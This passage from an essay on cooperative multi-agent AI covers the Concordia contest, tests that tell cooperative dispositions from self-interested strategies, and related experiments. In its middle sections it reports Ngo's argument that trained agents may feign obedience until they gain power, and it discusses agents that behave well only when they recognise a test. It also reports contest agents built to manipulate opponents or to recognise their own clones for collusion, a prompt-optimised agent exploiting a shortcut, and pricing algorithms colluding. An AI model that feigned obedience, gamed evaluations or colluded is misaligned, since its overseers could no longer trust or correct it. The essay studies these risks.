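| Rational-agent baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 |

MegaMind, which chose from several expert personalities to counter its opponents, fell from first place to last. Three other ways of combining the results put it fourth of six, so its last place depends partly on the method. All four methods put cgcal first. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the other agents without forgetting its own profit. The first-stage gaps among the top five were small, but the result shows that success with one set of newcomers does not always carry over to another.

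### Why agents failed at persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each environment with the abilities they thought it would require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when an environment was tagged as requiring persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The last of these is a form of norm enforcement, since an agent has to notice that someone isn't cooperating and respond in a way that keeps others cooperating.

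Persuading others and enforcing norms are harder than being willing to cooperate because they depend on changing someone else's behaviour. A worker who goes on strike loses a day's pay, and the strike fails unless enough colleagues join in. A cooperative agent that argues badly can therefore score lower than one that never considered striking. Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts to these results. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest scorers stood out for being weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

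Agents also failed in more basic ways, such as losing track of their goals, getting distracted from the task or making selfish choices. Entrants often found that agents said one thing and did another, and that they misread what others intended. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these problems to the underlying language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which sometimes produced no relevant output. An agent could therefore score low because its capability was limited rather than because it was uncooperative.

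The tags also overlap heavily with the environments. Every environment except Haggling is tagged for persuasion, and only Reality Show is tagged for convention following. With so few environments, nobody can be sure whether agents struggled with persuasion itself or did better at haggling over fruit for some other reason.

### How much Concordia fixes

Concordia makes it much harder to win with a plan for one particular game. Entrants knew the five kinds of environment, but the details changed and agents had to respond to whatever other players said, so they couldn't win by counting steps and lining up along a wall.

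In 2024, some entrants again tried to recognise their own agents. Secret AIgent included a clone detector so that identical agents could cooperate. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of the 26 ranked agents, both below the baseline, so the approach that helped to win in 2023 brought no obvious advantage this time. Two entries can't prove that handshakes don't work in Concordia, though, since these agents may have been weak in other ways.

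The scoring problem is less fully solved. In the ideal version of the test, an agent's score depends on how many players in its group cooperate. In the contest, a language model scored the outcomes for each player, and the ranking used the focal agents' results. This measures cooperation only if players can't raise their scores at someone else's expense, which is hard to guarantee in a bargaining game. Suppose a box of fruit is worth 1 coin to the seller and 3 to the buyer. Any price between 1 and 3 benefits both, but the seller gets almost none of the gain at 1.1 and almost all of it at 2.9. An agent has to cooperate to reach a deal, but any further increase in its score comes from bargaining harder.

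The organisers acknowledge that agents could exploit irrational players in some test scenarios. One entrant described the contest as zero-sum and designed an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said.

Some evidence suggests that the scores tracked cooperative behaviour. Smith and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs and rate traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency, and agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns. The ratings are based on what agents said and did, so they add information that the scores lack. But they come from another language model, which could rate a negotiator as fair just for being polite.

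Overfitting also remained a problem. Several entrants reported much lower scores in the final evaluation than in development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect tuning to the development scenarios as much as any basic limit on language models' ability to cooperate. The held-out scenarios revealed this weakness, as intended, but they also make the average of 0.426 a poor estimate of what even that model could achieve.

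The contest also provides almost no evidence about whether training with prosocial rewards, varied partners or opponent shaping produces cooperation with newcomers, because every entry used the same Gemma model and nobody changed its weights. Entrants wrote scaffolding, the code and prompts that determine what the model remembers, which questions it answers and how those answers become an action. Using one model kept teams with more money from buying a better one and made the agents easier to compare, but it means the results measure how well people designed agents around one small model from 2024.

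### Benchmarks from 2026

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language-model agents maintain their performance with unfamiliar partners in coordination games, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning do much worse with them. Players in those games share a goal, so we can learn little from the result about exploitation. According to the survey, when a language model fails to cooperate in a mixed-motive game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reason is unclear.

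*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether copies of one model can coordinate in a single round without communicating, each knowing that the other is a copy. In two-player games, most models did better than a game-theoretic benchmark in most types of game, especially when the players had to choose matching actions. Larger teams were far less reliable. These results concern the most familiar kind of partner, and they suggest that a language model may not need a handshake to coordinate with its copies if it already knows who they are.

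*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) comes closer to the mixed motives of the Concordia contest. Players race to complete secret objectives and can make non-binding private deals. Across more than 1,100 games, some of them with human players, the language-model agents kept their agreements more reliably than people did. They also accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people. New prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Only one player can win, so the win rate measures competitive success. Reporting it alongside reliability, which describes how an agent treats its partners, makes it possible to see whether the agent wins by keeping its deals or by breaking them.

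Two other related benchmarks are *M3-BENCH* (2026), which evaluates the process by which language-model agents play mixed-motive games, and *CoopEval* (2026), which tests mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas.

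## Is it a cooperative disposition or a strategy that pays?

A benchmark could measure every player's returns correctly without showing why an agent cooperates. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch may give weight to what its neighbours will eat, or it may have learned that taking the apple brings a fine. Its neighbours can't tell which of these explanations is right until they can no longer fine it.

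### Good behaviour in training fits both explanations

A learning algorithm adjusts an agent according to the rewards its actions earn, not its reasons for acting. Suppose two agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a grim-trigger partner and a 90% chance of another round. One values only its own points, and cooperates because it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain by defecting. The other values its partner's points as well. Both cooperate in every round and collect the same rewards, so training on those rewards can't favour either agent, however many rounds of this kind they play.

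With more varied partners, the two agents would sometimes act differently, but if rewards are selfish, this only strengthens the sceptic's case. Defecting against a partner that always cooperates earns more reward, so the algorithm reinforces it, as the mixed pool that Weis and colleagues used has already shown.

Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, makes a more general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like cognitive skills. He imagines agents that acquire such skills by competing and cooperating in a large simulated world. If they are rewarded for gathering food, they may also learn to form coalitions and amass resources, because both are useful in almost any situation. Developers then train one of these agents a little further to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could give up the goal of amassing resources, or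 it could keep the goal and infer that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely, because it takes only one additional inference, while giving up the goal means undoing what a very long period of training has reinforced.

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo writes that competition with other people plausibly drove the evolution of human deception and hunger for power, and he counts multi-agent training among the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Training agents with hostile co-players so that the agents learn to protect themselves could therefore also teach them to deceive.

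However, the argument from one extra inference applies only to an agent that already has a long-term goal and can plan around its trainers. A small network that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma may have neither the goal nor the ability to plan, and for such a network "cooperate after cooperation" is simpler than any scheme. Ngo himself was unsure whether it was useful to describe GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as having motivations. The sceptic's case gets stronger as agents become better at planning.

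Ngo proposed giving agents human instructions throughout the long period of training and rewarding them for obeying. Many of the instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience reliably earns reward. A commenter replied that agents could solve this task too by learning that obedience helps them survive and gain resources. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped it would make a large difference whether the new task was introduced 20% of the way through training or 99% of the way through, when the agents' goals are already fixed.

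### What a prosocial reward leaves open

Rewarding an agent for its co-players' success does not guarantee that it will develop a cooperative disposition. The reward is a number that changes the agent during training, and an agent could earn the same reward while pursuing any of several goals.

An agent trained in Cleanup on the group's average return may clean the river diligently for different reasons. It may value its co-players' harvest, value clean water for its own sake, or have no goal beyond repeating an action that used to raise its reward. Its behaviour in Cleanup would be the same in all three cases. On a new map where apples grow better in dirty water, an agent that valued the harvest would stop cleaning once it understood the change. The other two kinds of agent would keep cleaning, leaving everyone with fewer apples.

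Prosocial rewards can also reinforce unintended goals. An agent whose reward depends on other players still has a reason to accumulate resources, because it can use them to help others as well as itself. Unless its training is purely cooperative, it also earns reward for beating rivals.

It is unclear why the summed-reward language models that Piche and colleagues trained kept leaving coins to defectors. Doing so greatly reduced their own payoff, so a strategy of maximising their own points can't explain it. They may have given weight to the defectors' points, which their training reward included, or they may equally have learned a fixed routine for dividing coins that took no account of who benefited.

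Even a reward that produces the intended goal can make an agent pursue it too far. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by Steven Byrnes, describes two such rewards. "Sympathy Reward" is positive when the agent thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and "Approval Reward" is positive when it thinks that such a person thinks well of it. A very powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a permanent heroin drip, and one that simply wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would also make the agent take pride in being honest and helpful, as he thinks it does in people, and that this pride would restrain its pursuit of others' pleasure. But he finds the combined effect of the two rewards hard to predict.

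### The human precedent

People are the best evidence that selection for a payoff can produce a cooperative disposition. Human concern for others evolved under selection for reproductive success, yet many people return lost wallets in cities they will never visit again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal to train agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, with the aim of mimicking the evolutionary forces that made people generally cooperative. Developers would combine this training with tools for looking inside the agents.

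One such force is assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose a helper loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. If 80% of a helper's partners are helpers, it averages 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 points. If only 20% of a non-helper's partners are helpers, it averages 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Helpers do better and spread, even though each would score 1 point more in any single meeting by refusing to help. With random matching, both types would meet the same share of helpers, so non-helpers would always average 1 point more.

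Natural selection can favour helping for its benefits over many generations, even if individuals help simply because they like other people and never calculate those benefits. Similarly, if cooperation was rewarded during training, it doesn't follow that the trained agent cooperates for the reward. This is a good answer to the claim that such training can produce only instrumental cooperation. It leaves open how likely training is to produce a cooperative disposition instead, and what produced one in humans.

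In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that people have innate social drives, built into evolutionarily old parts of the brain, and that upbringing works on those drives. Raising a wolf or a chimpanzee in a loving human family doesn't turn it into a person, and often ends in serious injuries. If he is right, a social environment isn't enough on its own, and an agent whose reward contains nothing like a social drive has no reason to respond to that environment as a child would.

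Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, is far more optimistic. He points out that evolution balanced selfish drives with love and empathy, and he expects engineers to do at least as well. In his plan, agents begin with a selfish drive for "empowerment", roughly the ability to control their future. He thinks any agent that has to predict others in a social world will learn what they value, with no special effort by the designers. But the designers still have to find the part of the agent that represents those values and connect it to the part that determines what the agent pursues. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem and that engineers can solve this one. For him, the central difficulty is balancing the selfish drive against concern for others while the agent is still developing.

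Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much of human social behaviour is innate. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes says that people have an innate drive for status. Cannell says that children learn to seek status because their parents' beliefs and moods have huge effects on the children's surroundings. If children learn this drive from social life, agents might learn it in training too. Both writers, however, plan for designers to add a mechanism for concern for others, and neither expects a well-chosen environment alone to instil it in a selfish learner.

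Byrnes also argues that an agent that keeps learning after its release will settle on whatever behaviour suits its reward and the real world, much as adults who have moved away often drop the habits their parents taught them. He calls this a starting point rather than the whole truth, since early training could have lasting effects if an agent quickly takes irreversible actions or modifies itself to preserve what it currently wants.

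### Tests that separate the explanations

A tester can distinguish a cooperative disposition from a self-interested strategy by using situations in which the two predict different behaviour. Each situation below removes or changes the benefit of cooperating. The comparison also covers a third explanation, habit, because an agent that merely repeats what it learned can look very generous.

| Situation | Agent that maximises its own return | Agent that also values its partner's return | Agent that repeats a habit |
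|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Defects | Cooperates if the cost is low enough | Cooperates |
| Single meeting with a stranger | Defects | Cooperates if the cost is low enough | Cooperates |
| Choice that nobody can observe | Defects | Cooperates if the cost is low enough | Cooperates |
| Partner too weak to retaliate | Takes what it can | Holds back | Treats the partner like any other |
| Rising price of cooperation | Stops where its own gain ends | Stops later | Doesn't respond to the price |
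| Familiar "cooperative" act now harms the partner | Continues if the act pays | Stops | Continues |

A last round is the easiest test to arrange. If an agent values each of its partner's points at w of its own, then with the payoffs from the earlier table, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if w is at least 2/3. An agent that values its partner's points at half its own would defect, and a tester using only this game would wrongly call it selfish. Lowering the payoff for defecting from 5 to 3.5 lowers the threshold to 1/6, so testing an agent at several payoffs for defecting is much more informative than testing it at one.

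Cooperation in the last round is evidence of a cooperative disposition only if the agent understands that the round is the last. It would therefore be weak evidence in the 100-round games that Weis and colleagues treated as effectively endless. A tester could check an agent's understanding by leaving it alone in an orchard, where a competent harvester spares the last apples early in the episode and eats them just before it ends. If an agent doesn't do this for its own benefit, its last-round cooperation with others doesn't show that it passed up a chance to exploit them.

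Even in a single meeting, a selfish language model may have a reason to cooperate if it and the other player know that they are copies of the same model. If it expects the copy to make the same choice, it expects 3 points each if it cooperates and 1 point each if it defects. The stranger in this test should therefore be a different model, or a program whose choice clearly doesn't depend on the agent's.

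Unobserved choices are harder to create than they seem, because a patient selfish agent will behave well even when it is very unlikely to be caught. Suppose the agent defects once against a grim-trigger partner that has a probability q of finding out. From then on, both players cooperate if the partner doesn't find out and defect if it does. With δ = 0.9, the agent gets 32 if the partner never finds out and 14 if it does, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Defecting therefore has a higher expected payoff only if q is below 1/9, or about 11%. With δ = 0.99, q must be below about 1%.

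Byrnes worries that human decency works partly like this. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable AI could be so unlikely to get caught that the thought would never arise. In an imagined dialogue, his pessimist concludes that approval keeps people honest only while they have comparable power. His optimist replies that people also take pride in virtues nobody else sees, and that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem.

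Cannell proposes the most extreme test of how an agent treats partners too weak to retaliate. Agents grow up in a simulated fantasy world until one gains overwhelming magical power. It can then either give up its own life to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or rule the world forever at their expense. Human judges would score the choice, and the losing agents could say which winner's world they would prefer to live in. Designers can use milder versions long before this one, starting with simple tests of empathy. Cannell expects scores to fluctuate as agents mature and so wants many evaluations.

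Tests of this kind work only if agents are not trained on them. If developers reward agents for cooperating in last rounds, we can no longer tell whether the agents cooperate there out of disposition or because it earns reward. Cannell keeps the judges' scores out of the agents' own learning for this reason, but developers who discard the designs that score badly are still selecting for good scores. A sensible precaution would be to reserve whole categories for testing, for example by training on last rounds and unobserved choices and testing only on weak partners.

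### An experiment on helping at a loss

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) combines several of these conditions in one experiment. In economics, moral hazard in teams arises when a worker bears the full burden of an effort that others can't easily observe but receives only part of the benefit.

In Malenfant's game, each of two agents must choose an option for its own case. It can see how valuable each option appears, but not which one is unsafe. Only the other agent can find that out, by spending points on a query and giving up an easy 0.35 points for working on its own task. It can then post a warning on a public board. In the main version the warnings are anonymous, so an agent can't gain a reputation for helping.

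To isolate the incentive to help, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script. If the model queried, the team succeeded, and if it didn't, the team failed. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the model received a share α and its partner the rest. The cost of helping was the lost 0.35 plus the query cost k, so helping benefited the model itself only when

α > 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, the break-even share is 0.45. If the model's share is 0.40, it loses a net 0.05 points by helping, and its partner gains 0.60. An agent that valued its partner's points even a tenth as much as its own would help. The partner follows a script, so it can't reward or punish the model afterwards.

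Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, with nine query costs and a range of shares. Three of the models switched close to the break-even point:

| Model | Helps just below break-even | Helps at break-even | Helps just above break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

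The other two, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every combination of cost and share. Muse still helped more when its own share was high. Fable barely responded to the cost or its share, and it helped in 97.9% of decisions where helping lowered its own payoff.

Confusion doesn't explain this, because when Malenfant checked whether the models knew which choice gave them the higher payoff, Fable, Sol, Opus and Muse were right every time. In some of its written explanations, Fable acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

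Sol behaved as the table of tests predicts for an agent that maximises its own return, and Fable behaved as it predicts for an agent that values its partner's outcome. But Malenfant gave the models a private payoff as their objective, so Sol may look selfish only because it followed its instructions. Fable's near-constant helping could come from weighing the partner's gain, or from a trained habit of preventing anything labelled "unsafe". The amount of payoff Fable gave up by helping had only a small effect on its behaviour, which makes habit a serious possibility. A version of the game with the same numbers and no mention of safety would help to distinguish the two explanations.

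Opus is the oddest case. It helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, but in only 14.8% of those just below break-even, so it must have helped more often in some cases where it lost more. Neither selfishness nor a fixed weight on the partner's payoff predicts that.

### The same models in the full game

Malenfant also let copies of each model play the whole game without scripted partners. The team reward was now 0.5 points per agent, and each agent could earn another 0.15 by choosing the right option for its own case. Each agent gets 0.65 − k if both query and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that keeps its local reward while its partner queries gets 0.50. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a one-shot social dilemma, because both agents do better if both query than if neither does, but each gains by leaving the querying to the other.

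Sol and Fable's behavior was now almost reversed. Sol queried in 98.9% of cases at k = 0.15 and 70.0% at k = 0.30, but almost never at k = 0.40. Fable queried in 55.6% of cases when querying was free and 5.6% at k = 0.15. Its teams did not succeed at any value of k.

Sol looked selfish and Fable kind in the scripted test, but the reverse was true in the full game. One possible reason is the change in partner. A query guaranteed success in the scripted game, whereas in the full game it could be wasted if the partner didn't query too. Sol may also have expected its partner, a copy of itself, to reason as it did. One test with one kind of partner is weak evidence of a general disposition, even when the result is as clear as 97.9%. The full game used only 45 episodes per model at each cost, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

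### The same success without any help

Malenfant's study also shows how training can achieve the results of cooperation without cooperative behaviour. An optimisation method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote each model's instructions to improve the game score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it queried fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found a shortcut. In the standard game, the best-looking option is always the unsafe one. This isn't in the rules, but it can be inferred from the scores of many episodes, so the new instructions led each agent to avoid the best-looking option without asking anybody. Malenfant then froze the instructions and changed the pattern. When an option's appearance was unrelated to its safety, team success fell to 12.5%. When the worst-looking option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

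The shortcut served the whole team, so no agent was behaving selfishly, but the same logic applies as in the argument about motives. Two procedures gave identical results throughout training, and only a change that affected them differently could show which one the agents had learned.

Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, makes that change during training. It uses pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so the shortcut can't work, and it credits each query for what it contributes to the outcome. With instructions from CREDIT, Muse and Opus continued to query and warn under all three patterns. This is a good model for training cooperation because designers can rule out a rival explanation by including cases where it fails. They can't rule out every rival explanation this way, though, and an agent may still be helping in order to earn credit.

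### Looking at the procedure as well as the payoff

If testers can't tell an agent's motives from its payoffs, they can try to examine how it decides. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a setting where this is unusually easy. The agents, all based on the language model Kimi K2, wrote programs that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game for them. Before each new match, every agent could read the program its opponent had used last time and rewrite its own.

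Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and a third group could use deception wherever it helped. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, so the scores alone were weak evidence of how the agents played. The differences were clearer in the agents' programs. Agents with the cooperative instructions relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly. Agents with the deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints.

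The experimenters knew each agent's objective because they had written it. A trained neural network has no written objective of its own and no short program to read. Its written reasoning may help, as Fable's did, but a model can write a reason that played no part in its choice. Hubinger's and Cannell's proposals both include tools for inspecting an agent's internal workings, which would give testers evidence beyond its behaviour.

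Another approach is to hold the agents fixed and change the institutions around them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the CoopEval benchmark does this with repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four have strong theoretical guarantees, but their effectiveness differed sharply in practice. If the models cooperated out of a settled disposition, the choice of mechanism shouldn't matter so much. Perfectly rational, self-interested agents should also have responded well to all four. Current language models seem to fit neither description exactly, so there is reason to treat both as ideal types and measure how far a given agent departs from each.

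### Habits that come from human text

An agent that starts as a random network and learns only by playing can learn to cooperate only through that play, whereas a language model has read about cooperation before anyone trains it to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that tit-for-tat appears very often in training data, while the Coin Game has no equally famous strategy. A model that plays tit-for-tat may therefore be recalling a strategy it has read about.

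Changing the labels may not stop a model from recognising the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models tested, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% when random strings replaced every name in it, so it could work from the code's structure with hardly any verbal clues. This suggests that calling the moves A and B, as Piche and colleagues did, offers limited protection, although predicting what code will do is a different task from recognising a game from its payoffs.

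The cleanest way to isolate the effect of training is to run the same tests before and after it. If a model cooperates in 60% of known last rounds before any multi-agent training and in 65% afterwards, training accounts for at most 5 percentage points of that cooperation. If the model falls from 60% to 10% but cooperates more in the earlier rounds, training has probably replaced a habit the model already had with a strategy that earns more reward. A control group given the same amount of training with neutral rewards would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

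Inherited cooperation isn't necessarily worse than trained cooperation. A model that learned from human writing to leave something for others might do so in situations that no game designer would think of. But it may also have learned from the same writing that defecting in the last round is the rational choice. Piche and colleagues saw a drift towards greedy behaviour in self-play, which shows that a cooperative habit learned from text can disappear quickly once other behaviour earns more reward.

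### When the agent recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the agent believes its situation is real. Cannell gives the example of a religious agent that believes its life is a test with a reward in the afterlife. It has a selfish reason to behave well, so observers can no longer tell whether it is altruistic. A language model is in the same position if it recognises an evaluation and expects developers to retrain or withdraw models that fail. A test that offers a supposedly unobserved choice doesn't work if the model knows that a researcher will read the log.

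A short calculation shows how quickly this weakens the evidence. Suppose an agent with a cooperative disposition cooperates in 95% of last rounds. A selfish agent cooperates in 5% of them if it believes the situation is real and in 95% if it recognises a test. Before the test, the tester thinks the two kinds of agent are equally likely.

| Chance that a selfish agent recognises the test | Probability of a cooperative disposition after one cooperative choice |
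|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

If a strategic agent recognises the test 100% of the time, the test can't distinguish it from an agent with a cooperative disposition, because both behave the same way. Repeating the test many times doesn't help if an agent that recognises one version recognises them all.

Defection is still evidence against a cooperative disposition, since an agent trying to pass the test would not defect. This inference is less certain for language models. A model that recognises a textbook Prisoner's Dilemma may defect because it treats the task as an exercise with a correct answer and no real partner to harm. Tests that only award points in a prompt are therefore less informative than tests that give the model reason to think its choices have real consequences.

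Cannell would solve this by keeping agents from suspecting a test. They would grow up inside simulated worlds with primitive technology and no concepts such as computation or simulation, and the designers would avoid religions that promise judgement after death. Information could leave the simulation, but almost none could enter. He warns that an agent that had absorbed much of the internet could work out that it was in a simulation, which would spoil the procedure.

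Current language models are agents of that kind. Their developers can't remove what the models know about experiments, so they would have to hide the tests among ordinary tasks, where cooperating with another program puts the model at a slight disadvantage and nothing suggests that its behavior is being scored. Byrnes doubts that sandbox testing and inspecting an agent's internals would be enough on their own. He would also want an explanation, from a "yet-to-be-written" textbook, of how the agent's drives and experience produce its motives.

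## Which cooperative disposition should training aim for?

Even a developer with perfect tests of an agent's motives would have to decide which motives to train. There are three main candidates, and each guards against a danger that another does not.

| Target | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional concern for co-players | Taking advantage of partners that can't retaliate | Greedy newcomers exploit it |
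| Reciprocity | Exploitation by greedy newcomers | It allows an agent to take from partners that never retaliate, and mistakes can start feuds |
| Concern for people outside the game | Cooperation at somebody else's expense | The agent has to judge who counts, and by how much |

### Unconditional concern

An agent with unconditional concern gives its co-players' returns the same weight however they behave. It can treat a newcomer well without first working out what kind of agent the newcomer is, and it never starts a cycle of retaliation. But greedy newcomers can exploit it, as they exploited the reward-sharing agents in Melting Pot. It also rewards greed, so a newcomer that is still learning will learn to be greedy.

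The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that people would be unlikely to deploy an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent usually acts for somebody, and what it gives away belongs to that person. A shopping agent that valued the seller's money exactly as much as its user's would have no reason to bargain, because the price only moves money from one to the other. Its user would soon switch to one that bargains.

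This argument is about which agents people will use, and it doesn't show that concern for others is a bad motive. The shopping agent would have a reason to bargain if it put a smaller weight on the co-player's return.

### Reciprocity without kindness

A reciprocating agent resists defectors, but it may still exploit a partner that never defects. Split No-Comm, a game in which players divide hats, books and balls, shows how much it does so.

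The hand-written cooperator in that game asks for all of an item when only it values the item highly, none when only its partner does, and half when they value it equally. Under the game's rules, two such cooperators would average 127.5 points each. The other figures in the table are averages measured by Piche and colleagues.

| The cooperator's partner | Partner earns | Cooperator earns | Total |
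|---|---|---|---|
| Another cooperator | 127.5 | 127.5 | 255.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | 134.0 | 102.7 | 236.7 |
| Constant defector | 141.7 | 68.3 | 210.0 |

Compared with full cooperation, the Advantage Alignment agents gained 6.5 points and their cooperating partner lost 24.8. They took a little under half of the extra points that a constant defector would have taken. An agent that valued its partner's points only 27% as much as its own would have preferred full cooperation. The partner's score had a standard deviation of 19.4 across the eight training runs, so some agents were probably much greedier than others.

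Reciprocity doesn't protect partners that never retaliate. Outside experiments, such partners could include a simple program, an agent too weak to notice what is happening, or a person who isn't paying attention.

A developer who checks only that an agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection could also approve an extorter, which does both. The developer would detect the extorter by also pairing the agent with a partner that never retaliates and recording what that partner earns.

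A mixture of the two targets looks better than either alone. The agent would retaliate enough to make exploitation unprofitable and give its partner's return enough weight to leave a harmless cooperator alone. In Split No-Comm, that weight could be fairly small.

### Forgiving mistakes

Reciprocating agents also need a way to recover from accidental defections. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other defects in the next round, and the first retaliates in the round after that. They then take turns earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3, until another mistake breaks the pattern.

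Suppose instead that each player forgives a defection with probability g. If g is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. More forgiveness would end the feud sooner, but it would also tempt a partner to defect on purpose. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points immediately. In the next round it loses 3 points if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. For a patient partner, the occasional defection pays when

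2 > 3(1 − g), that is, when g > 1/3.

An agent can therefore forgive up to a third of defections in this game without encouraging more. The right rate depends on the payoffs, so a fixed rate learned in one game may be too low or too high in another.

There is little evidence on whether trained language models have learned to forgive. In the game Piche and colleagues recorded, the Advantage Alignment agent resumed cooperating after its partner did, which is no more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Two players who each waited for the other to cooperate first would both keep defecting.

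Developers might also try to remove the motives that prolong feuds. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest changing the human-written data or the training process to make models less vengeful and less prone to treat every interaction as zero-sum. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) has funded a project by Mia Taylor on whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. But removing every inclination to punish would bring back the problem of the exploitable altruist.

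### Newcomers with other conventions

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with mixed motives end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to. Reciprocity mainly addresses conflict. It doesn't help prevent miscoordination, and it can make collusion easier.

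To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on what drivers should do when an emergency vehicle approaches. One learned a US convention of moving to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving to the left. Although each had learned a good rule, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models.

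Nobody in that experiment had anything to gain from blocking the road. An agent that judges its partners only by results could still mistake the other driver for a defector, and retaliating would make matters worse.

The same confusion can arise over what counts as fair. In Trust-and-Split, one agent may believe that all ten coins should go to whoever values them most, while a newcomer believes in splitting them equally. When the first agent holds the winning hand, it asks for ten and the newcomer asks for five. Each looks greedy by the other's standard. If both reciprocate, they will punish each other even though both were trying to be fair.

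Talking beforehand solves much of this when agents share a goal, because one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. When motives are mixed, an announcement may be a bluff, and an agent may call a convention fair only because it benefits from it. A reciprocating agent therefore needs to be able to recognise an unfamiliar convention, and to be patient enough to check for one before it retaliates.

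### People outside the game

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made the original case for treating cooperation as its own research field. They argue that because AI systems will drive among other cars and negotiate for people, these systems will need to understand others, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. They want the field to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, but recognise that this can come at the expense of anyone left out.

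Imagine two petrol stations, each run by a pricing agent. If both charge a low price, each makes a profit of 1. If both charge a high price, each makes 3. If one undercuts the other, it makes 5 and its rival makes 0. For the agents, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Suppose that high prices at both stations leave customers 6 worse off than low prices do, partly because some of them stop buying. The stations together gain 4, so the stations and customers as a whole lose 2.

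Reciprocity and unconditional concern for the other station would both keep the high price in place, and the concern would make the problem worse. An agent that ignores its rival's profit gains 2 from the high-price arrangement, so it would prefer low prices if it gave the customers' losses a weight of more than 1/3. An agent that values its rival's profit as much as its own counts a gain of 4, so it would have to give those losses a weight of more than 2/3.

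Pricing algorithms may already have learned to collude. Hammond and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where there were two competing stations, and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the prices rather than from the algorithms' workings, but a learning system can come to collude because collusion is profitable, even if nobody intends it.

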